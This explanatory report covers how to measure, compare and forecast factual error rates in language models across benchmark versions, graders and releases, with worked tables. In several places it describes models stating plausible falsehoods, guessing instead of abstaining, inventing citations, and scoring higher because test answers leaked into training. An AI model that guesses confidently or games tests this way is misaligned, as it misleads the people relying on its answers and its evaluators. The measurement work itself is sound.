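# Forecasting factual error rates in language models and deciding how far to rely on them

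## What counts as a factual error and how it becomes a rate

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that write text in reply to a request. Lawyers, doctors, journalists and officials use them to look up facts, summarise documents and draft reports, but some of what the models write is false. To measure how much, developers and outside testers ask each model many questions, compare its replies with known answers, and repeat the test when a new model replaces an old one. Organisations can use the results to make a rough forecast of how the next model will do and to decide how much of a model's output a person still has to check. Both uses depend on what the testers counted as an error and what they divided the number of errors by. Published rates differ on both points, sometimes even when they have the same name.

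A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A neural network computes how probable each possible next token is, given the text so far. The program adds one of the likely tokens and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Developers set those probabilities mainly in pretraining, when they adjust the network until it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false. The network therefore has only fluent language to learn from. Spelling follows regular patterns, and large models rarely get it wrong, but a person's birthday follows no pattern. If the date was rare or absent in the training text, the most probable continuation is often still a date, in the right format and in a grammatical sentence, and a reader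 can't tell from the wording whether it is correct.

OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot about Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the company's own researchers. The chatbot gave three different titles for Kalai's doctoral dissertation and three different birthdays, all wrong. The usual word for such output is hallucination, which OpenAI defines as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". Later stages of training remove some of it, though common tests still score a lucky guess higher than "I don't know".

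### Three outcomes and the rates built from them

Many tests grade a model's response to a question with a single right answer as correct, wrong, or an abstention, which means the model gave no specific answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, uses the example of a question that asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. An answer of 28.0 is wrong, and a reply that the model is not certain of the value is an abstention. AA-Omniscience adds a fourth grade, partially correct, for answers such as 25, which is accurate but less precise than the question required.

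Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly, and the wrong-answer rate is the share answered incorrectly. The error rate among attempts excludes abstentions from the denominator, so it measures how often a model is wrong when it answers. Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, including abstentions, so it measures how often a model guesses when it does not have the right answer. The net score is accuracy minus the wrong-answer rate, on a scale from −100 to 100.

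OpenAI published all three outcomes for two of its smaller models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The first three rows below are the company's figures, and the other rows are calculated from them.

| Measure | Calculation | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini (older) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | correct ÷ all questions | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong-answer rate | wrong ÷ all questions | 26% | 75% |
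| Abstention rate | abstained ÷ all questions | 52% | 1% |
| Error rate among attempts | wrong ÷ (correct + wrong) | 26 ÷ 48 = 54% | 75 ÷ 99 = 76% |
| Hallucination rate (Artificial Analysis) | wrong ÷ (wrong + abstained) | 26 ÷ 78 = 33% | 75 ÷ 76 = 99% |
| Net score | correct − wrong | −4 | −51 |

The older model, o4-mini, has slightly higher accuracy than gpt-5-thinking-mini. The newer model does better on the other rates. Its wrong-answer rate is lower by about two thirds, and its error rate among attempts is lower by less than a third. Most of the improvement came from answering fewer questions. For every hundred questions, o4-mini attempted 51 more than gpt-5-thinking-mini, which gave it 2 more correct answers and 49 more wrong ones. The newer model was right to hold back, but it was still not a good source on these questions, because more than half of the answers it gave were wrong.

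The table also exposes a trap in the vocabulary. OpenAI uses "rate of hallucination" for wrong answers as a share of all questions, which gives 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Artificial Analysis's definition, applied to the same answers, gives 33%. To get from the second kind of figure to the first, multiply it by the share of questions the model did not answer correctly:

wrong-answer rate = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

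Converting hallucination rates into shares of all questions can change how two models compare. On the first version of AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues recorded 16% accuracy and a 26% hallucination rate for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded 67.2% accuracy and a 72.6% hallucination rate for Anthropic's much stronger Claude Fable 5.1. The second hallucination rate is nearly three times the first. But multiplying each rate by the share of questions the model didn't answer correctly gives similar results: Haiku gave a wrong answer to 22% of all questions and Fable 5.1 to 24%. More than half of the answers Haiku gave were wrong, compared with about a quarter of Fable 5.1's, because Haiku got so few right.

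### Equal net scores, unequal risks

A net score combines correct and wrong answers in one number, which makes it convenient for ranking models, but very different models can get similar scores. For example, Artificial Analysis' current test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives both Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon a net score of about 46.

| Measure | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
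| Accuracy | 68.4% | 48.3% |
| Hallucination rate (Artificial Analysis) | 70.0% | 4.3% |
| Wrong-answer rate | 70.0% of 31.6 = 22.1% | 4.3% of 51.7 = 2.2% |
| Abstained or partially correct | 9.5% | 49.5% |
| Error rate among attempts | 24% | 4% |
| Net score | 46.3 | 46.1 |

Of the test's 3,000 questions, Fable 5.1 answered about 660 wrongly and Argon about 67. Of the answers each model gave, about one in four was false for Fable and about one in 23 for Argon. But Argon was more cautious and left about half of the questions without a full answer, so a person would have to look those up elsewhere. A researcher who verifies every lead anyway may well prefer Fable, which gives 20 more correct answers per hundred questions. Argon is much safer for someone who passes answers on without reading them.

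(The error rates among attempts in the table leave out partially correct answers, which Artificial Analysis counts among the non-correct responses. They matter little. In the September test Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions, while its correct and wrong answers came to about 91%, so only some 2% were partial.)

The tie depends on how heavily the score penalizes errors. A net score of 46 fits a model that gets 46% right and abstains on the rest, but it also fits one that never abstains and gets 73% right and 27% wrong. Jackson and colleagues adapted the score from an earlier proposal in which the tester sets the penalty for a wrong answer, and they set it equal to the reward for a correct one. With a penalty three times as large, Fable 5.1 would score 2 and Argon about 42. With half the penalty, Fable would lead 57 to 47. Jackson and colleagues also note that a model that declined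 every question would score zero, enough for fourth place among the 36 models they first tested. Every one of those models attempted at least 42% of the questions.

For these percentages, Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer, on subjects such as law, health and software engineering, and they told each model to answer only if confident. Everyday questions would normally produce fewer errors, and a user who doesn't give that instruction may see fewer abstentions. The figures for Fable 5.1 also describe a product rather than a single model, because Artificial Analysis ran it with a setting that sends requests flagged by Anthropic's safety system to other Claude models. Both models had newer versions by mid-November 2026, when Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked Gemini 4 Neon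 and Claude Fable 5.2.

### Answers from memory and answers from documents

AA-Omniscience is a closed-book test, so the model has no search tool or documents and must answer from what it learned in training. Much professional use is grounded, meaning that the model answers from search results or documents the user supplies. A closed-book rate is a poor guide to a grounded one because search can supply a fact the model never learned, and a model can misread a document that contains the right answer. Recalling facts and answering from sources do overlap somewhat as abilities. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model needs background knowledge to search well, since it has to understand the terms and acronyms in a request before it can look for the right thing.

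For grounded answers, a tester also has to choose whether to check them against the source document or against the world, and state which. This choice hardly comes up in a closed-book test. Suppose a contract gives the wrong date for a statute, and a model summarises the contract. If the summary repeats the date, it is faithful to the contract but false about the world. Silently correcting the date would make the summary true but unfaithful. AA-Omniscience takes its answers from authoritative publications, so it measures truth about the world, as far as those publications are right. Harvey LAB-AA, a set of 120 legal tasks that Artificial Analysis runs with material from the legal software company Harvey, compares each document the model writes with the source files for the task.

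### Claims, responses and citations

The answer to a short factual question usually contains one claim, so a wrong claim and a wrong response are the same thing. A legal memo or a patient summary may contain dozens. The tester can then count the share of claims that are false, or the share of responses that contain at least one false claim, and the second number can be many times the first. If 2% of claims are false and errors fall independently, the chance that a response with 20 claims contains an error is

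1 − 0.98²⁰ = 33%

If 2% of claims are false and errors are independent, a response with 50 claims has a 64% chance of containing at least one error. But real errors may cluster. Without assuming independence, the chance for a 20-claim response could be anywhere from 2%, if all the errors fell in responses where every claim was false, to 40%, if no response contained more than one error.

Harvey LAB-AA counts by response, so a document that meets every other requirement gets no credit if it contains one material hallucination. For GDP.pdf, a test of questions about long professional documents, Artificial Analysis reports both the share of attempts that meet every criterion and the average share of criteria met. The criteria cover more than factual accuracy, but the same arithmetic applies to factual errors. Gemini 4 Neon, at its high setting, met every criterion in 33.4% of attempts, which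 Artificial Analysis places level with the best scores so far. Tasks have about 13 criteria on average. If failures were independent, a model could reach that score by meeting about 92% of the individual criteria, so the same work could be reported as a success rate of either 33% or 92%.

Which count to use depends on how the output will be used. An editor who corrects a draft line by line needs the rate per claim to estimate how many corrections to expect. A court that receives a filing, or a ward that acts on a discharge summary, relies on the whole response and so needs the rate per response.

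Citations need their own count because they can fail in two ways. The source may not exist, as when a model invents a court case with a plausible name and number, or it may exist but not support the claim. A catalogue search is often enough to catch the first failure, but someone has to read the source to catch the second. Neither check settles whether the claim is true, since a model can attach an invented reference to a true statement or support a false one with a real article that contains the same error.

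The failure rate for citations also depends on which citations are in the denominator. Suppose a report has 100 citations, of which 10 point to sources that do not exist and 18 point to real sources that do not support the claim. The failure rate is 10% when the tester checks whether sources exist. When the tester checks whether they support the claim, it is 20% if only the 90 real sources are included, and 28% if all 100 citations are included and the nonexistent sources count as failures.

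Some tests that mention citations apply neither check. AA-Briefcase, for example, has models carry out simulated business projects, and language models grade the work against a checklist. The graders are given only the submitted files, not the sources cited in them. Artificial Analysis instructs them to judge whether a citation is present, specific and well formed, so a well-formed citation to the wrong document could pass.

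Because errors can be counted in so many ways, a new model can improve on one measure and get worse on another. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon at the end of September 2026 and Gemini 4 Carbon four weeks later. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), Carbon's accuracy on AA-Omniscience v1.1 was 58%, 10 points above Argon's, and its net score was 54, up 8 points and the highest of any model at the time. The hallucination rate also rose, from 4% to 11%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers rose from about 2% to almost 5%. An office that used Argon's answers without checking them would have had about twice as many false ones after switching to the higher-ranked model. Deciding how far to rely on the next release requires knowing which of these rates is falling, how predictably it falls, and what work can go unchecked at that rate.

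## Building a series of scores that can be compared across releases

A falling error rate means little unless testers measured every release in the same way, and tests change almost as often as models do. AA-Omniscience used three grading models and two sets of questions in its first year. A change of questions, grader or settings can cause a break in the series, shifting the same model's score by as much as the difference between one release and the next. Anyone building a series has to choose a test, record its breaks, and link the scores across each break using only models that testers ran both before and after it.

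### Choosing a test

SimpleQA has a long run of closed-book scores. Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published its 4,326 short questions in 2024, in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*. A language model grades the replies. Each question was included only if two people independently reached the same answer. A third person then answered a sample of 1,000, and Wei and colleagues used the disagreements to estimate that about 3% of the dataset was faulty. They also favoured questions that OpenAI's models of the time got wrong, which kept the test hard but biases comparisons in favour of later models. A model used for the selection scores worse than it would on an ordinary sample, so a successor that is no better overall, but fails on different questions, will appear to have improved.

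In *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), Lukas Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions. They removed near-duplicates, balanced the topics, resolved conflicts between sources and revised the grader's instructions. The cleaned set is the better choice for new models, but its scores can't be added to a series that began with the original. Both sets are public, including the answers, so developers may train on them, intentionally or not.

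OpenAI avoids that problem with PersonQA, a set of questions about people that it keeps private. PersonQA works for comparing successive OpenAI models as long as the company doesn't change the questions, which nobody outside OpenAI can check. It is of little use for comparing models from different developers.

AA-Omniscience covers models from many developers and keeps most of its questions private. Jackson and colleagues had an automated agent write the questions from source documents, then revise or discard any that were too easy, ambiguous or tied to one source. For example, one question asked which case dealt with remoteness of damage in contract law. Several cases did, so the agent narrowed the question to a Privy Council case from 2020. Automation makes the test easy to extend, but people review the answer key instead of writing it. Each model is tested once. In ten repeat runs of a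 sample of models, the net score had a standard deviation below 0.005. That figure is presumably on a scale from −1 to 1, which would make it less than half a point on the published scale, because changing one answer among 6,000 moves the published score by more than 0.01. Chance differences between runs are far smaller than the breaks described below.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), from Google researchers, has four parts. FACTS Parametric is closed-book, FACTS Search gives every model the same web-search tool, FACTS Multimodal uses questions about images, and FACTS Grounding requires long answers based on a supplied document. Language models grade the answers. The leaderboard averages the four parts into one score, which can stay flat when newer models get better at search but worse at answering from memory, so a series should track each part separately.

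Vectara, a search software company, has models summarise documents and uses its own trained classifier to flag summaries with statements the document does not support. Its hallucination rate is the share of summaries flagged, which is different from what Artificial Analysis measures under the same name. The test measures only faithfulness to the source, so a summary that was copied word for word from the document or left out the main point would still pass.

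These tests mostly grade a single reply. *HalluHard* (Fan et al., 2026) tests conversations, with 950 opening questions on legal cases, research, medical guidelines and coding, and follow-up questions after each reply. The models have to cite sources for their factual claims, and a grader with web access retrieves the sources and checks the claims against them. Unlike SimpleQA, HalluHard can therefore detect a false statement in the first reply that the model builds on in the third. The drawback is that the grader is complicated and its verdicts depend on what it finds online that day.

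### When the grader changes

On 6 August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) switched the model that grades AA-Omniscience from Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The original grader was Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, which Jackson and colleagues picked because it agreed with human graders better than three alternatives did. Artificial Analysis chose Luna on similar grounds and re-scored its published results. It called the effect small because most models moved by less than a point on its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests.

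The hallucination rate moved much more. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) put its rate at 50%. After the change of grader, the board that Jackson and colleagues maintain showed the model with 61% accuracy and a net score of 37. Those two figures are enough to recover the new rate:

wrong-answer rate = 61 − 37 = 24%

hallucination rate = 24 ÷ (100 − 61) = 62%

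Because the board rounds to whole numbers, the true figure could be anywhere from 58% to 65%. That puts the break between 8 and 15 points, which fits the rise of about 11 points reported for that day. The model had not changed, but its Intelligence Index rose from 61 at launch to 63, so a reader who followed only that headline score would have seen a slight improvement.

The hallucination rate is this sensitive because correct answers are not in its denominator. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 20 wrong, and the other 20 replies are abstentions or partly correct. Its hallucination rate is 20 ÷ 40 = 50%. If a stricter grader marks four of the partly correct answers as wrong, the rate becomes 24 ÷ 40 = 60%. Oddly, a more lenient grader would raise it too: if those four answers count as correct, the rate is 20 ÷ 36 = 56%. In general, moving 1% of all questions from partly correct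 to wrong adds

1 ÷ (1 − accuracy)

points. That is 2.5 points for a model with 60% accuracy but only 1.2 for a model with 16%. So the same change of grader tends to produce a bigger break for the strongest models, the ones a forecaster cares most about. The wrong-answer rate would rise by one point in both cases.

Mixing launch scores with re-scored ones can create a false trend. Artificial Analysis found in July that Opus 5's rate was 14 points above that of its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8, which puts Opus 4.8 at 36%. Both figures predate the new grader, so that comparison is fair. Comparing the 36% with Opus 5's re-scored rate would instead show a rise of about 25 points, much of it due to the grader.

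Luna also grades OpenAI's own models on this test. Artificial Analysis takes more precautions with AA-Briefcase, its set of simulated business projects. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, judge models from three developers split the grading to reduce favouritism toward a judge's own model family, and the same judge always grades a given checklist item. Short factual answers with a fixed key leave less room for favouritism than essays do, but a single grader's habits still affect every score.

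### When the questions change

Artificial Analysis updated AA-Omniscience from v1 to v1.1 in October 2026, halving the set from 6,000 questions to 3,000. It removed saturated questions and the 600 it had published, added new questions, and fixed others that were ambiguous or wrong. It warns against comparing the two versions directly. It also renamed the main score from Omniscience Index to Net Score but kept the same formula.

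A question is saturated when nearly every model answers it correctly and it no longer separates them. Removing saturated questions lowers scores, and Artificial Analysis notes that most models have a lower net score on v1.1 for that reason alone. The hallucination rate can improve instead. Gemini 4 Argon's fell from a reported 15.1% on v1 to 4.3% on v1.1, which would look like one of the best improvements of the year on a chart that combined the two versions.

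Faulty answer keys may explain some of that fall. When the key is wrong and the model is right, the grader records an error, and these false errors matter most for a model that makes few real ones. If Argon's accuracy on v1 was about 50%, as it was on v1.1, its wrong answers fell from roughly 7.5% of all questions to 2.2%. Correcting the key for about one question in twenty could account for that if Argon had already been answering those questions correctly. A weaker model would have abstained on many of them and gained little from the corrections. But Claude Fable 5.1, which answers more questions correctly than Argon, should also have benefited, and its wrong-answer rate was only slightly lower on the new version. The removal of easy questions may have hidden its gain, or something in Argon's setup may have changed between the two runs.

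Errors in the answer key also limit how low any measured error rate can go. If the key were wrong on 3% of questions, a model that answered every question correctly would score 97% accuracy. The other 3% of its answers would all be marked wrong, so its hallucination rate, as Artificial Analysis defines it, would be 100%. On v1.1, Argon has about 67 wrong answers. If the key were wrong on 1% of the questions, or 30 of them, and Argon had answered those correctly, nearly half of its recorded errors would be mistakes in the key.

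Leaks, by contrast, make a model look better than it is. Artificial Analysis (2025) published 600 of the v1 questions to help developers build more factual models, and any developer could then train on them. For v1.1 it released a fresh public set and compared scores on public and private questions across 86 models. The correlation was 0.991 and the average difference was 0.2 points, with the public scores slightly lower. An average over 86 models could hide one that had seen the answers. The comparison also dates from the launch, when models had had little chance to learn the new public questions, so it mainly provides a baseline. If a later model scores several points higher on the public questions than on the private ones, that will be a sign of leakage.

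Vectara's break was even larger in relative terms. Until November 2025 its leaderboard used about a thousand short documents, many of them news articles, and the best models had error rates of 1% or 2%. The company then switched to more than 7,700 documents, some as long as 32,000 tokens, from fields such as law, medicine and finance. GPT-5's error rate was below 2% on the old documents and above 10% on the new ones. No correction factor can make the old and new scores comparable, because summarising a short news story and summarising a long contract are different tasks.

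Two organisations can also run the same questions and produce separate series. Artificial Analysis and Surge AI, which made GDP.pdf, use the same 100 tasks. Surge AI gives the model the original PDF and has Gemini 3.5 Flash judge the answers, while Artificial Analysis extracts the text first and uses GPT-5.6 Luna as the judge. Artificial Analysis advises against comparing the two sets of scores.

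### Settings, fallback models and missing rows

Many current models let the user choose how much computation the model spends before answering. Artificial Analysis tested Opus 5 at five effort settings, and on one test of office work the highest used about eight times as many output tokens as the lowest. On AA-Omniscience v1, Jackson and colleagues recorded 61% accuracy at the maximum setting and 60% at the one below. Accuracy could differ more at lower settings. Companies often publish results at maximum effort, so an office that runs the model at a lower setting won't get the same results.

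A fallback model especially complicates comparisons between generations. Opus 5 ran with Opus 4.8 as the fallback for flagged requests. If 5% of questions go to the older model and its wrong-answer rate is 10 points higher, the newer model appears half a point worse than it is. The effect on the overall figure is small, but it could be much larger in a single subject, such as virology or computer security, if most of the diverted questions are there.

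Leaderboards also gain and lose models. On v1, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate at 1%, followed by G9v3-3B at 12% and Cohere's Command A+ at 14%. On v1.1, the lowest rates are 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14% for Command A+. The two small models either scored worse on the new questions or are no longer on the board. Someone tracking the best available rate would see it rise from 1% to 4% and might conclude that models had become less reliable, when the list had changed. A series should follow named models or a fixed rule, such as each developer's most capable release.

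Some rows are wrong. An older copy of the board from Artificial Analysis gave Claude 4.1 Opus a hallucination rate of 0%. At launch, Jackson and colleagues had recorded 36% accuracy and a net score of 4.8 for that model, which means 31 wrong answers per hundred questions and a hallucination rate of about 49%. The zero most likely stands for a missing value, but a spreadsheet that imported it would show a perfect rate in 2025 and much worse results since.

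### A procedure for linking versions

1. Choose one rate and write down its denominator. The wrong-answer rate is easier to link than the hallucination rate, because regrading 1% of the questions can't move it by more than one point.
2. Fix the settings: effort level, access to tools, fallback model and any instruction to abstain. Treat a release tested under other settings as a separate series.
3. Record the test version, the grader and the date with every score, and keep launch scores and re-scored ones in separate columns.
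4. Check each row against the identity from the first section: net score = accuracy − hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy).
5. Compare two models on a version that includes both, if there is one. Link versions only when there is not, and only through models tested on both.
6. Add the uncertainty of the link to every score that crosses it.

Raschka, in *AA Intelligence Index*, gives a good public example of the third step by keeping the scores from two versions of that index in separate fields of an online gallery of models. A model with no published score on the new version gets "N/A" in the new field, even if it had a score on the old version. The gallery does include Artificial Analysis's own estimates while a test is pending, and anyone fitting a trend should mark those or leave them out.

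The move from AA-Omniscience v1 to v1.1 is an example of a link. Three models have hallucination rates on both versions from after the August change, so Luna graded all six results and differences between the versions are not due to a change of grader.

| Model | v1 | v1.1 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command A+ | 14% | 14% | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 72.6% | 70.0% | −2.6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 15.1% | 4.3% | −10.8 |

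The average change is −4.5 points, and the standard deviation of the three changes is 5.6. To estimate a v1.1 rate for a model that has only a v1 rate, subtract 4.5. The standard error of that estimate has to cover both the uncertainty in the average and the spread between models:

5.6 × √(1 + 1/3) = 6.5 points

With only three models, a 95% range extends 4.3 standard errors in each direction (the value of Student's *t* with two degrees of freedom), or 28 points. Opus 5 has a rate of 62% on the re-scored v1 board, so its estimated rate on v1.1 would be 57%, with a range from 29% to 85%. That range is too wide to tell whether Opus 5 guesses more or less often than Fable 5.1, which has 70%. However, the two models can be compared without a link because the same grader scored both on v1, where Opus 5 had the lower rate, 62% against 72.6%.

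More linking models would help only up to a point. With 86 models and the same spread, the standard error would still be 5.7 points and the 95% range about 11 points in each direction, because averaging over more models doesn't reduce the differences between individual ones. Command A+ and Argon, for example, were about one point apart on v1 but about ten apart on v1.1, so no formula that uses only the v1 rate can be right for both. A better link would also have to use something else, such as accuracy or the developer, and estimating its effect would take far more than three models.

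The errors add up when a series crosses two breaks. Opus 4.8 had a rate of 36% in July under the old grader. Adding the 12 points by which the Opus 5 figure rose, and then subtracting 4.5 for the new questions, gives an estimate of about 43% on v1.1. The link across the August change rests on one model, which provides no measure of spread at all. Borrowing the 5.6 points from the October link gives a standard error of 5.6 × √2 = 8.0 for that step, and if the two errors are independent, the total is

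√(8.0² + 6.5²) = 10.3 points

Even with the narrower multiplier of 2 that suits large samples, the range for Opus 4.8 is about 23% to 64%. A forecaster is better off plotting a line for each of the three combinations of grader and questions, and judging the direction of change within each line.

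## The record for answers from memory

Between late 2024 and late 2026, the best models nearly doubled the share of hard questions they could answer from memory. Their wrong answers fell much less steadily, because developers also changed how readily their models guess, often making them guess more in one release and less in the next.

### Early tests, 2021 to 2025

In *TruthfulQA* (2021), Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans asked language models 817 questions that people often answer with a popular misconception, such as what happens to someone who cracks their knuckles a lot. The best model was truthful on 58% of them, compared with 94% for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful. Lin and colleagues attributed this to larger models reproducing their training text more closely, including its misconceptions.

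That finding applies to questions on which much of the training text is wrong. On SimpleQA, where the facts are obscure but undisputed, bigger models did better. Wei and colleagues found in 2024 that OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 38% of the questions correctly and the smaller GPT-4o mini 9%. Both models answered almost every question, so GPT-4o was wrong on 61% and GPT-4o mini on about 90%. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons at length before it replies, got 43% right and 48% wrong, and declined to answer 9%.

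The reasoning models that followed abstained less often. In April 2025 OpenAI reported hallucination rates of 16% for o1, 33% for o3 and 48% for o4-mini on PersonQA, its private test of questions about people. Accuracy also rose, from 47% for o1 to 59% for o3. OpenAI said both rates were higher for o3 because it makes more claims overall. If both rates are shares of all questions, o1 attempted 63% of them and o3 attempted 92%.

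AA-Omniscience later ranked the models in the same order on different questions. The accuracy and hallucination rates that Jackson and colleagues listed in March 2026 imply that o1 was wrong on 45% of all questions, o3 on 54% and o4-mini on 60%. The rise on PersonQA was therefore not specific to that private test.

### Flagship models up to April 2026

The table shows AA-Omniscience v1 results from March 2026, except for GPT-5.5, whose results are from April. All of them predate the August change of grader. The words in brackets are effort settings, and "xhigh" means extra high. The last two columns can be calculated from the two before them.

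| Model | Released | Accuracy | Hallucination rate (Artificial Analysis) | Wrong-answer rate | Error rate among attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | Dec 2024 | 35% | 69% | 45% | 57% |
| OpenAI o3 | Apr 2025 | 38% | 87% | 54% | 58% |
| GPT-5 (high) | Aug 2025 | 41% | 82% | 49% | 55% |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | Nov 2025 | 38% | 51% | 32% | 46% |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | Dec 2025 | 44% | 80% | 45% | 51% |
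| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | Apr 2026 | 57% | 86% | 37% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (reasoning) | Nov 2025 | 46% | 60% | 32% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | Feb 2026 | 46% | 61% | 33% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Jun 2025 | 39% | 87% | 53% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview (high) | Nov 2025 | 56% | 91% | 40% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Feb 2026 | 55% | 50% | 22% | 29% |

Across six successive OpenAI models, the wrong-answer rate rose, fell twice, rose again and then fell. The error rate among attempts changed less erratically, because extra guesses add some correct answers as well as wrong ones, but it still rose five points from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2.

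The November 2024 version of GPT-4o was wrong on 30% of all questions, a smaller share than GPT-5.5 a year and a half later, but it attempted only about half of them. About three in five of the answers it gave were false, compared with about two in five for GPT-5.5.

The two Claude models are practically tied, since a difference of half a point on 6,000 questions could come from the choice of questions. Jackson and colleagues recorded a higher net score for Opus 4.7 in April, 26 against 14 for Opus 4.6. Its accuracy was no higher than 56%, the third-best on the board, so it was wrong on at most about 30% of the questions.

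Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, were less accurate. In March, the most accurate of them, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had an accuracy of 34%, compared with 56% for the best closed model. Open-weight models varied just as widely in how often they guessed. Alibaba's largest Qwen3.5 model was wrong on 61% of all questions and Z AI's GLM-5 on 25%. Of the models in the table, only Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a lower wrong-answer rate than GLM-5.

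These are averages over six fields, and the best model depended on the field. At the test's launch in November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found Claude 4.1 Opus ahead in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and xAI's Grok 4 in health and science. A hospital choosing among those three by overall net score would have picked Claude, even though Grok 4 scored better on health questions.

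### Separating knowledge from guessing

Since the wrong-answer rate is the share of questions not answered correctly multiplied by the hallucination rate, a change in it splits exactly into two parts:

knowledge effect = change in share not correct × average hallucination rate

guessing effect = change in hallucination rate × average share not correct

The averages include both the old model and the new one. "Knowledge" is a loose label here, since accuracy includes lucky guesses and excludes questions that a model could have answered correctly but left unanswered.

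GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are a good pair to try this on. OpenAI released Sol by 10 July 2026, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), and Astra on 3 September. Both ran at maximum effort, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) puts their hallucination rates at 92% and 51%, with accuracy up 4 points. The September board gives an upper limit for the accuracy itself. Astra's high setting led with a net score of 44 and Jackson and colleagues had 43 in third place, so Astra at maximum effort scored 43 at most. With a hallucination rate of 51%, that means an accuracy of about 62% at most, and 58% for Sol. At those values:

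Sol: 42% not correct × 92% = 38.6% wrong

Astra: 38% not correct × 51% = 19.4% wrong

knowledge effect = −4 × 71.5% = −2.9 points

guessing effect = −41 × 40% = −16.4 points

Wrong answers fell by half, and about 85% of the fall came from guessing less. That share hardly depends on the exact accuracy. If Astra's accuracy were 57% instead of 62%, the effect of guessing less would be 18 points, and the effect of knowing more would still be 2.9 points because it depends only on the rise in accuracy and the two hallucination rates.

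Claude Opus 5, released the same summer, went the other way. Artificial Analysis measured a 7-point rise in accuracy over Opus 4.8, nearly twice Astra's gain, while the hallucination rate went from 36% to 50%. Opus 4.8 can't have had a net score above 33, the record until June, which limits its accuracy to about 51%. Taking 50%, and therefore 57% for Opus 5, wrong answers rose from 18% to 21.5% of all questions. The knowledge effect was −3.0 points, almost the same as Astra's, but extra guessing added 6.5. The direction doesn't depend on the assumed 50%, because wrong answers rose for any Opus 4.8 accuracy below 75%. (All of these are launch figures, from before the change of grader.)

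The next table splits nine changes in the same way, in percentage points. The rows for GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5 use the accuracies estimated above. Other releases came between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5.

| Change of model | Wrong-answer rate | Knowledge effect | Guessing effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 to o3 | 45% to 54% | −2.9 | +11.3 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 49% to 32% | +2.0 | −18.7 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 32% to 45% | −4.1 | +16.8 |
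| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 | 45% to 37% | −10.9 | +3.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | 39% to 19% | −2.9 | −16.4 |
| Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 | 18% to 21.5% | −3.0 | +6.5 |
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 | 22% to 24% | −1.2 | +3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3 Pro | 53% to 40% | −15.1 | +1.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro | 40% to 22% | +0.5 | −18.2 |

Changes in knowledge reduced wrong answers in seven of the nine rows and added no more than 2 points in the other two. Changes in guessing increased wrong answers in six rows. Guessing fell in the other three, which had the largest drops in wrong answers. Knowledge was the main reason wrong answers fell in only two rows, Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5.

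Google's gain with Gemini 3 Pro also appeared on a second test. Google's launch figures showed accuracy on SimpleQA Verified rising from 54.5% to 72.1%, about 18 points, compared with 17 on AA-Omniscience. Three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro had nearly the same accuracy as its predecessor but gave little more than half as many wrong answers. The hallucination rate fell further with Gemini 4 Argon, to 15.1% on v1. The grader changed between the 3.1 Pro and Argon results, but the new grader raised the rates of the two Claude models scored under both, so the change probably doesn't explain the fall. Gemini 4 Carbon reversed some of this improvement. On v1.1, Carbon's higher accuracy reduced wrong answers by 0.7 points relative to Argon, but its greater tendency to guess added 3.1 points.

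Anthropic's Fable models reached their high net scores mostly through knowledge. When Fable 5 came out in June, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a net score of 40, 7 points above the previous record, and attributed the lead mainly to accuracy. The Decoder reported a hallucination rate of 55%, in the middle of the field. The June result includes answers from Opus 4.8, because Anthropic's safety system diverted 9% of the questions to that model. Fable 5's hallucination rate was 63.6% in September, when Artificial Analysis compared it with Fable 5.1 after the change of grader, so the table uses only the September figures. In that comparison, Fable 5.1's accuracy was 1.8 points higher, but it also gave 1.8 points more wrong answers, so the net score did not change.

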